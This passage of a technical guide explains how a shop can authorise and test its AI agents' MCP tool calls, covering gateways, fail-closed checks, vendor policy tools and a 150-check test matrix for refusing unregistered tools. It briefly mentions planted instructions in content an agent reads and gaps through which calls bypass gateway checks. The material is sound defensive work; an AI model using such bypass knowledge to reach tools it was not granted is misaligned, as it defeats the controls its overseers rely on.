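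A companion draft covers calls that need approval first. In the OpenID Foundation's example, an agent attempts a payment above a set threshold, and the decision service replies that a manager could approve it. After the manager approves it, the service evaluates the request again before the payment can proceed. The shop could handle refunds above £50 this way.

### When the check cannot be completed

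An enforcement point fails closed if it refuses a call whenever it can't complete the check. The AuthZEN profile requires this when the decision service is unreachable or returns an invalid response. If the enforcement point allowed those calls instead, anyone who could overload the decision service could bypass every limit.

When the system fails closed, an outage of the decision service also stops legitimate work. At 200 refunds a day, spread evenly, an hour's outage would delay about eight. Baran cites guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, that requires a safe fallback for highly capable agents, such as passing the work to a person or halting the agent. The shop's staff could issue the eight refunds by hand. For urgent work, such as restoring a failed website, the organisation should run a second copy of the decision service rather than let calls through unchecked,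 which would remove the limits during an emergency.

Reusing stored decisions reduces the load on the service, but a stored decision, like a token, can outlast the permission behind it. The shop might reuse a decision about delivery-time lookups for up to one minute, but it should make a fresh decision for every refund, because each refund changes the total that the next check must use.

A stored decision must also apply only to calls with the same customer, agent, tool version and arguments. Otherwise, one caller's permission could cover another caller's request, as in the AuthCache faults that Huang and colleagues found. Storing decisions saves little time, since each check takes around 8 milliseconds. The enforcement point should refuse a call if the stored decision has expired and it can't get a new one.

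A change to a tool's definition can break a rule without producing an error. Suppose version 1.5.0 of the refund tool renames `amount` to `total`. A rule that treats a missing amount as zero would then allow a refund of any size. Under the AuthZEN profile, a mapping that refers to a missing argument counts as an error, and the tool must not run. Baran recommends the same approach but points out that a renamed field would then cause an outage, so developers should review changes to a tool's arguments before releasing them.

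Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* (2025), a draft specification, detects such changes by storing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each tool's description and another of its argument format. It raises a critical alert if either changes. The shop's gateway should then refuse the tool, as it would any other unapproved version.

### Google Cloud and Microsoft

Google Cloud lets administrators write deny policies that apply to MCP tools. Google Cloud's *Prevent read-write MCP tool use* gives an example that blocks everyone from calling any tool that isn't labelled as read-only. Its condition is:

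```
api.getAttribute('mcp.googleapis.com/tool.isReadOnly', false) == false
```

The first `false` is the default for tools with no label, so the policy blocks them too. An administrator can attach the policy to one project, a folder of projects or the whole organisation. Conditions can also refer to the tool's name, the Google service and the OAuth client that makes the call.

None of these attributes describes a call's arguments, so a policy based on them could stop the marketing agent from using a tool but could not limit the support agent to £50. The policy also depends on the read-only label being correct. Google checks these attributes only for the permission to call MCP tools, so an agent that can reach the same database through its ordinary interface needs a separate restriction there.

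Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which was in public preview in April 2026, is open-source software that sits between agents and tool servers. It checks each call against an organisation's rules before the call runs, then allows it, denies it or requires approval. It also scans tool descriptions for hidden instructions and inspects what the tools return. Microsoft claims, based on internal tests, that evaluating a typical set of rules takes less than a millisecond. That figure covers only rule evaluation, whereas the 8.3 milliseconds for AEGIS includes sending the call to the checking service.

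The draft specification for the toolkit's gateway sets out the checks in this order:

1. Refuse the call if the tool is on the denied list.
2. Refuse it if there is an allowed list and the tool isn't on it.
3. If the tool is on the sensitive list, ask for approval, and refuse the call without it.
4. Refuse the call if the agent has used up its allowance of calls.
5. Otherwise, allow it.

The specification requires every component to fail closed, but its second check dangerously permits every tool when the allowed list is empty. An administrator who removed the last approved tool from the list would therefore make all the others available, except those on the denied list. The shop would need a separate rule that refuses everything by default.

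In Microsoft's own assessment, the toolkit fully covers seven of the ten risks in OWASP's list for MCP and partly covers the other three, which include unregistered servers. The toolkit checks each call separately, so it can't yet detect a harmful series of calls if the rules allow each one.

### Whether one gateway is enough

The case for a central gateway is mostly practical. An organisation can write its rules once and apply them to every agent and server behind the gateway, including servers whose code it can't change. Permit.io, which sells authorisation software, makes this case in *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec*. In its design, the gateway forwards only approved requests, and a further check in the tool server is optional. Tulshibagwale and Olivier also treat the gateway and the server as alternatives, and call checking in both places "possible, but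 redundant". Separate checks can also become inconsistent. Andreasyan lists copying the same check into three services as a common mistake.

Michael Schwartz, chief executive of the identity software company Gluu, argues the opposite in Biometric Update's *AI agent delegation via MCP has gaps a Murderbot could walk through*. He says that relying on a gateway means trusting all the traffic beyond it, and that each service needs its own policy engine. He accepts that this would produce many more decision logs for people to deal with. Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also requires checks at every step and at the final tool, interface or data system. It still has gateways check the agent's credential and pass on only a narrower one.

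Neither side offers incident figures, and several participants sell the design they recommend. The value of a second check at the tool server depends largely on whether calls can reach a service without going through the gateway. If the tool server accepts connections only from the gateway, checking the same rule again adds little beyond protection against a fault in the gateway. If a developer's laptop can connect directly, its calls bypass the gateway's rules. Even with that direct route closed, anyone who holds the payment system's key can still call the payment system.

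A gateway and a tool server can enforce the same set of rules by querying one decision service. The shop could use the gateway to refuse agents and tools that have no grant, and the tool server to check the order's owner and the total refunded. It should also limit the payment key to refunds and store it only on the tool server. If the shop can build only one check at first, the best place for it is `issue_refund` in the tool server, because a check there also covers calls that bypass the gateway.

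## Showing that unregistered tools are refused

The shop now has a register, grants and at least one program that checks calls against them. To test whether the checks work, somebody has to make calls that should fail, because a legitimate refund goes through with or without the checks.

### The claim and its cases

The shop wants to show that no call to an unregistered tool takes effect, from any caller, by any route in scope. A tool is unregistered if it is missing from the register, or if the register approves it only in another form or for another caller. A call takes effect if it changes data, sends something out or returns data that the caller shouldn't have. The last condition is needed because tests would otherwise miss forbidden tools that only read data.

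The claim covers the routes the shop undertakes to control, here the gateway and the tool server. Anyone who holds the payment key can still call the payment system directly, so the written claim should explicitly exclude that route. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for approving single high-risk actions, also leaves it to each organisation to ensure that every route to an action passes through the check.

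| Case | Example at the shop | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Name never registered | A developer installs a tool and tells nobody | No register entry |
| Tool withdrawn | `bulk_refund` left the register in November but is still installed | No current entry |
| Tool approved for another agent | The marketing agent calls `issue_refund` | No grant for this caller |
| Definition changed | The server now runs version 1.5.0 of `issue_refund` | The register approves only 1.4.2 |
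| Grant expired | The support agent calls `issue_refund` on 1 April 2027 | G-12 ended on 31 March |
| Server nobody approved | An agent connects to the forgotten test server on a laptop | The address isn't in the register |

Withdrawal and expiry also need a time limit, because some agent programs fetch the list of approved servers only once a day. The shop should write down the longest delay it accepts, such as five minutes, and test against that.

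### Calling the tool without the model

If a tester asks the support agent to use a forbidden tool and the agent doesn't use it, the tester learns very little about whether a call would be refused. The model may have declined, chosen another tool or not had the forbidden one in its list, and in each case no enforcement point received a call to refuse.

The tester should therefore write the `tools/call` request and send it directly to each enforcement point. `mcp-server-kubernetes` hid forbidden tools but still ran them when called, a fault that only a direct call could expose. Huang and colleagues sent their test calls through a proxy that gives local and web-based servers the same interface, so one script can test both kinds.

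These calls should run in a test copy of the shop's system, with invented data and credentials that work nowhere else. Each agent needs its own test token because Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) tells developers not to rely on the `clientInfo` field for security decisions.

The forbidden tool must really exist. A call to an invented name fails even on a server with no checks at all, because the server has nothing to run. The shop can install a harmless tool that leaves a visible trace:

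```
tool test_marker(code):
    add a row to the table test_markers: code, time, caller
    return "marked"
```

Every test call uses a different code, so the tester can tell which call wrote each row. Calls to the shop's ordinary tools need to be traceable too. In the test copy, a stand-in for the payment system can record every request it receives. For a tool that reads customer records, the tester can add an invented customer and look for the customer's name in the reply.

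The tester then compares the reply with the trace:

| Reply | Trace | Meaning for a forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | None | The check worked |
| Refusal | Present | The tool ran anyway, perhaps before the check |
| Success | None | Unclear: something else supplied the reply, or the trace is broken |
| Success | Present | The check failed |

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a test of an agent program made by Metere's company, Enclawed. The program checks each call against a list of allowed tools. The test replaces the network connection with a stand-in that counts every attempt to send something. The program refused all 31 names that were not on the list, and the count stayed at zero. It accepted the two that were.

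Metere also tested the signed statements that servers use to prove their identity. The program accepted two valid statements and refused 12 others, each made by changing one thing in a valid statement so that the tester could see which check caused the refusal. The tests exposed a fault in an earlier version, which didn't properly check that a statement belonged to the address it came from. These are a vendor's tests of its own product, but the main set is public and anyone can rerun it.

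### A permitted call for each refusal

A broken system that refuses every call would pass a test made up only of forbidden calls. AWS warns that its gateway denies every call, including those a policy permits, if the gateway itself lacks the permissions it needs to evaluate policies.

Each forbidden call therefore needs a control, a permitted call that must succeed and that differs from the forbidden one in a single respect:

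| Case | Control, which must succeed | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|
| Never registered, or withdrawn | `test_marker` with a temporary register entry and grant | The same call after the shop removes the entry |
| Approved for another agent | Support agent refunds £38 | Marketing agent makes the same call |
| Definition changed | `issue_refund` 1.4.2 | The same call after an unapproved change to the description |
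| Grant expired | A call one minute before expiry | The same call one minute after |
| Unapproved server | `test_marker` on an approved server | The same tool on a copy at an unlisted address |

A pair of calls can give a misleading result if something other than the grant causes the refusal. In the expiry test, the token must stay valid for both calls, or the server will refuse the second one because of the token and the test won't show whether it checks the grant. Each order also has a total refund limit of £50, so a second refund of £38 on order 4417 would fail for that reason alone. The tester has to reset the order between calls.

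The test of an unapproved server has to start from the machine where the agent runs, because that machine's network rules should help block the connection. The tester should also read the unapproved server's own log. If the log shows a tool call, the call reached the server before anything refused it.

### 150 checks for three agents

OWASP's *Authorization Testing Automation Cheat Sheet* recommends writing permissions as a matrix of roles and features, then generating the tests from it. Its sample program calls every service as every role. The program reports an error if a reply is neither the expected "allowed" code nor the expected "denied" code, so a crash isn't counted as a refusal.

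The sample checks only HTTP status codes, but a tool server can put a refusal inside an ordinary result with status 200. The shop's program therefore has to read the whole reply as well as the trace.

Suppose the shop has three agents and 20 registered tools, which make 60 pairs. The register contains grants for 19 pairs, and calls for the other 41 must fail. The shop also tests five unregistered names. Four belong to tools installed on the test server: `test_marker`, one tool awaiting review, and two withdrawn tools. The fifth, `no_such_tool`, matches no tool and shows how the server answers an unknown name.

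| Agent | Granted tools | Registered tools without a grant | Unregistered names | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 8 | 12 | 5 | 25 |
| Marketing | 4 | 16 | 5 | 25 |
| Stock | 7 | 13 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | 19 | 41 | 15 | 75 |

Running these 75 checks at both the gateway and the tool server makes 150. Of these, 38 calls must succeed and 112 must fail.

The expected answers should come from the register, because the owners approved its contents. If the tester took them from the gateway's rules, a mistake in a rule would also appear in the expected answers, and the check would pass despite the mistake.

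There are only 19 grants for 20 tools, so at least one registered tool has no holder, and the matrix contains no permitted call to it. The tester needs a temporary grant for each such tool in the test copy, and temporary entries for the four installed tools that aren't in the register. These controls are in addition to the 150.

Testing the tool server separately requires a test machine that can connect to it directly, which the agents' machines can't do. Otherwise every call would fail at the network, including the 19 that should succeed. A further check should confirm that an agent's machine can't connect to the server directly.

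The tester also has to space out the calls. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit how fast callers use tools, and 150 calls in a few seconds could exceed the limit. A refusal for that reason doesn't show whether the caller has permission to use the tool, so the tester should repeat the call later.

The matrix covers tools that are unregistered, withdrawn or approved for another agent. The tester has to alter the set-up between two calls to test a changed definition, an expired grant or an unapproved server, so those pairs of calls run separately from the matrix. Another registered tool adds 6 checks to the matrix, and another agent adds 50.

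### Tracing an unexpected success

Suppose 138 of the 150 checks give the expected result and 12 don't. All 12 are calls through the gateway, in which each of the three agents successfully used each of the four installed but unregistered tools. The tester picks one, the marketing agent's call to `test_marker`, and works back from it:

1. The tester repeats the call with a new code. A new row appears in `test_markers`, so the first one wasn't left over from an earlier run.
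2. The tester looks up the same call at the other entry point. The tool server refused it when it came directly from the marketing agent.
3. The gateway's log contains the decision "allow" for this call and the name of the rule behind it. The gateway did carry out a check, so the fault is in the rule.
4. The rule permits every caller to use every tool on the gateway:

```
permit(principal, action,
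       resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway");
```

5. The new row in `test_markers` gives the gateway as the caller. The gateway had used its own token, and the tool server skipped the register check for any call that carried it.

HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes the arrangement in step 4, in which a baseline rule permits everything and further rules forbid particular tools. The shop had written rules forbidding all 41 registered pairs without a grant, so those checks passed, but it had no rule forbidding unregistered tools.

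The shop should delete the baseline rule and write one permission for each of the 19 grants. Once a set of policies is attached, AWS's gateway refuses any call that no rule permits, so the unregistered tools need no rules of their own. The gateway should also obtain a token that identifies the agent to the tool server, so that the server can make its own check. The tester should then repeat all 150 checks, since the new rules might block a call that ought to succeed.

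The gateway had also let the three `no_such_tool` calls through, and they failed only because the tool server had no tool by that name. If the shop had used five invented names, all 15 calls would have looked like refusals and the faulty rule would have stayed in place.

### What a pass proves about a fixed rule

If the same call always gets the same decision, testing it once is enough. A clean run therefore proves only that 112 particular calls failed and 38 succeeded under one version of the software and rules. Drawing conclusions about other tool names requires knowing the rule that decides each call.

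Metere used a language model to generate 27,025 different tool names that were not on the allowed list. The program refused them all without attempting to use the network. Metere describes this as full coverage, but no test can cover every possible name because the number of names is unlimited. The better argument that the program refuses all unlisted tools is that it compares each name exactly with a short list, and the tests show it doing so correctly every time.

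#### Formal analysis of the policy

Formal analysis considers every possible request at once. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains how this works for Cedar, the language of the rule above. Software turns the rules into mathematical formulas and looks for several kinds of mistake:

- *A rule that never permits anything.* One example requires a customer to be both a Gold and a Platinum member.
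- *A rule that always permits.* Another accepts orders of at least 100 items or of fewer than 100.
- *Rules that conflict.* One rule permits Gold customers' refunds below $100, while another forbids their refunds below $500, which cancels the first.

The software can also compare two versions of a policy. In AWS's example, a rule excludes limited-edition products from a bulk discount, and a developer adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. An order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount, which the old rule refused. The software reports the new version as more permissive, even though an extra condition can look stricter.

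The shop could write its 19 grants as a reference policy and compare the gateway's policy with it. Any call that the gateway's policy permits but the grants do not is a fault. This comparison would have exposed the baseline rule before anyone sent a call, but it would have missed the tool server's trust in the gateway's token, because that was in the server's code.

For that reason, Hu, Kuhn and Yaga (2017) recommend both methods in *Verification and Test Methods for Access Control Policies/Models*, their guidance for the US standards agency, NIST. The first step is to verify the policy with a model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach for one that breaks a stated requirement. The second is to test the finished software against the expected answer for every combination of inputs. A later NIST report explains how to write requirements that involve time, which would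 suit "after withdrawal, nobody can use the tool until the shop registers it again".

Hu and colleagues warn that a policy can meet all its stated requirements and still permit too much. In one of their examples, the rules end with "otherwise grant", so any request that no earlier rule covers is granted. The shop's baseline rule had the same effect. Hu and colleagues suggest also checking that the policy grants no permissions beyond the intended ones.

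They also change rules deliberately to test the checks. If the checks still pass with a rule reversed, none of them was testing that rule. The shop can do the same in its test copy by restoring the baseline rule. The corrected tool server should now refuse the calls that this rule lets through the gateway, so the run has to check the gateway's log and report a failure wherever it contains "allow" for an unregistered name.

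Testing every combination becomes impractical when decisions depend on many conditions. Ten yes-or-no conditions have 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen tests can cover every combination of values for any two of the ten, but they may miss a fault that appears only when three conditions combine. The shop's matrix is small enough to test in full.

### Behaviour that varies

Some decisions can differ from one attempt to the next, so a tester can only sample them. A language model may classify the same task in two ways, one copy of a gateway may have newer rules than another, or a call may arrive while somebody is withdrawing its grant.

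Suppose each forbidden call has the same probability *p* of getting through, and the calls are independent. The chance that *n* calls in a row all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 1%, a clean run of 300 would happen only about 4.9% of the time, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. After such a run, the tester can put the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit is:

```
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)     (roughly 3/n)
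```

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 59 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single failure in 300 trials raises the limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to calls like those in the sample, under the same conditions. Sending one request 300 times to one copy of the gateway does not test the other copies. Attackers look for the inputs most likely to work, so a random sample of requests can make the system look safer than it is. Even at a true rate of 1%, the gateway would let through about ten of every thousand forbidden calls.

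Timing is one of the harder things to test by sampling. Wu and colleagues built a small program that issues single-use permissions. In each of 100 trials, 32 callers tried to use the same permission at the same time, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a permission while another revoked it, and every trial ended in a valid state.

On their own, 100 trials without a failure limit the failure rate for similar races to about 3%. The design is a stronger reason for confidence, because the program's store handles conflicting requests as if they came one after another. But that store was in the memory of a single program, and a service spread over several machines might behave differently. Wu and colleagues say their results do not show that a working installation is secure.

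The shop can avoid most of this uncertainty by making the register check a fixed rule. A classifier can still narrow what a registered agent may do for one task, but it should not decide whether an unregistered tool is refused.

### Unknown tools and forbidden tools

A call can fail because the tool doesn't exist or because the caller may not use it. The current tools specification from Model Context Protocol defines a reply only for the first. It classes an unknown tool as a protocol error, with this code:

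```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 61,
 "error": {"code": -32602,
           "message": "Unknown tool: no_such_tool"}}
```

For a forbidden tool, the reply depends on why the server refuses. If the token lacks a scope, Model Context Protocol's authorisation rules call for status 403 with the error `insufficient_scope`. If the scopes are sufficient but no grant exists, the developer has to choose a reply. One choice is an ordinary result with a marker for failure:

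```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 62,
 "result": {"resultType": "complete", "isError": true,
            "content": [{"type": "text",
              "text": "Refused: no grant for this tool"}]}}
```

The developer could also define a new error code, which should lie outside the range reserved for the message format. A third choice is to reply that the tool is unknown, which hides its existence from the caller. The choice can affect whether the agent's model sees the refusal, because the specification recommends that clients show the model `isError` results so that it can correct its request, but makes this optional for protocol errors.

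The code `-32602` is weak evidence of a refusal, because the Model Context Protocol also requires it when a request lacks a mandatory field, such as the protocol version. A tester who forgets that field will get the same code from every tool, so the control will also fail and reveal the mistake.

The server may also reply `input_required`, which means that it needs more information before it can finish. The tester should count this as a failure to refuse, because a caller who supplies the information may be able to continue.

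Published software doesn't always follow the specification. kaigritun (2026), a contributor to the protocol's TypeScript software kit, reported in February that the kit answered calls to unknown tools with an `isError` result and gave the error code only in the text. DePasqualeOrg, another contributor, reported the same behaviour in the Python kit. Later versions may have corrected this, so the test program should recognise both this response and the specified one, and record which version of the kit it tested.

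#### Two agent frameworks

Agent frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agent programs, also produce their own errors. OpenAI's Agents SDK raises a `ModelBehaviorError` exception when a model calls a nonexistent tool or produces badly formed arguments. The SDK looks for the tool only among those the developer gave to that agent, so calling a tool approved only for another agent raises the same exception as calling an invented one. Because the agent program stops the call, it doesn't appear in the gateway's log or the tool server's.

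The Pydantic AI framework lets developers add code that runs just before a tool. That code can cancel the call by raising `SkipToolExecution` and supply a result in the tool's place. If the supplied result is "Your request has been noted", a forbidden call appears to have succeeded, and only the missing trace shows that the tool never ran. The developer's code should log such a cancellation as a refusal.

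A test program can also mistake a gateway's configuration error for a refusal. Classmethod's *When an InternalServerException occurs after linking a Policy Engine* found that AWS's gateway returned `AuthorizeActionException`, with the words "Tool Execution Denied", when a call had no matching permission. The gateway returned `InternalServerException` when it lacked the permissions to evaluate its policies. The test program should accept only `AuthorizeActionException` as a refusal.

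#### Reasons in the log

The log should give an exact reason for each refusal, whatever the caller sees:

| Reason in the log | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| `unknown_tool` | A mistyped or invented name, or an old tool list | Refresh the agent's list |
| `not_registered` | Somebody installed a tool without approval | Find out who installed it, then review or remove it |
| `no_grant` | A missing grant, or an attempt at misuse | Ask the agent's owner what it was doing |
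| `definition_changed` | An update that nobody has reviewed | Review the new version |
| `grant_expired` | The owner forgot to renew the grant | Ask whether the agent still needs it |
| `check_failed` | The decision service is unavailable | Restore the service |

If every refused call appeared as "tool error", the serious ones would be hard to find. Two hundred calls to a tool name that no longer exists probably mean that an agent has an outdated tool list. But if the marketing agent tries even once to issue a refund, somebody may have planted an instruction in something it read, and the attempt deserves attention the same day.

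In the test, the expected reason for refusal is `unknown_tool` for `no_such_tool` and `not_registered` for `test_marker`. If `test_marker` returns `unknown_tool` instead, that suggests the tester forgot to install it.

### The evidence to keep

A statement that "all 150 checks passed" is of little use a year later unless somebody can see what the tester did. The shop should keep:

- the versions of the register, the policy, the gateway, the tool server and the software kits;
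- every test call, without its token;
- the expected result and the full reply;
- the trace, or the search that found none;
- the log entries from each enforcement point;
- the date and the name of the tester.

One entry, from the run after the shop has corrected its rules, might read:

```
check:        061, at the gateway
date:         14 December 2026
tester:       the shop's security analyst
versions:     register 31, policy 12, shop-tools 1.4.2
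caller:       marketing-agent
call:         test_marker, code 061-B
expected:     refusal, reason not_registered
reply:        isError, "Refused: tool not registered"
refused by:   gateway, reason not_registered
trace:        no row with code 061-B
control:      061-A, with temporary entry and grant:
              succeeded, row present
```

The "refused by" line is necessary because both the gateway and the tool server can check a call that goes through the gateway. If the gateway lets a forbidden call through and the tool server stops it, the caller still receives a refusal and no trace appears. The failure of the gateway's check is visible only in the logs.

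Someone who didn't write the rules should run the test or at least review the results. The records also need protection from later changes. Metere's software and Microsoft's governance toolkit both keep hash-chained logs, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. A person who can rewrite the entire log can build a new chain, so the shop should store the latest fingerprint separately.

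Because a test copy can differ from the live system, the shop should compare their versions and settings, then make a few calls to `test_marker` on the live system, with a control for each. That tool only adds a row to its own table, so a call that unexpectedly succeeds does no damage.

### When to repeat the test

OWASP observes that most authorisation problems appear when an update adds or changes a feature and nobody works out the effect on permissions. It recommends repeating the tests at every release. The shop should also repeat them after:

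- registering, changing or withdrawing a tool;
- adding an agent, or changing a grant or rule;
- updating the gateway, the decision service, the tool server or a software kit;
- opening a new route, such as switching a local server to HTTP;
- changing the login system or the way tokens identify callers;
- restoring a backup, which may bring back withdrawn tools and old grants.

A remote server's operator may change it without telling the shop, so the test also needs to run regularly, perhaps once a week. AWS recommends continually comparing the agents' actual settings with the register and alerting somebody to any difference. Between tests, this comparison can find an unapproved tool within minutes, but it doesn't call any tools, so it can't detect a gateway that has the right settings and doesn't enforce them.

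Once the shop has written the program, running all 150 checks takes little effort, and nobody has to guess which ones a change might affect. If a forbidden call succeeds before a release, the shop should delay the release. If one succeeds on the live system, the shop should switch off the tool or close the route until staff find the cause.
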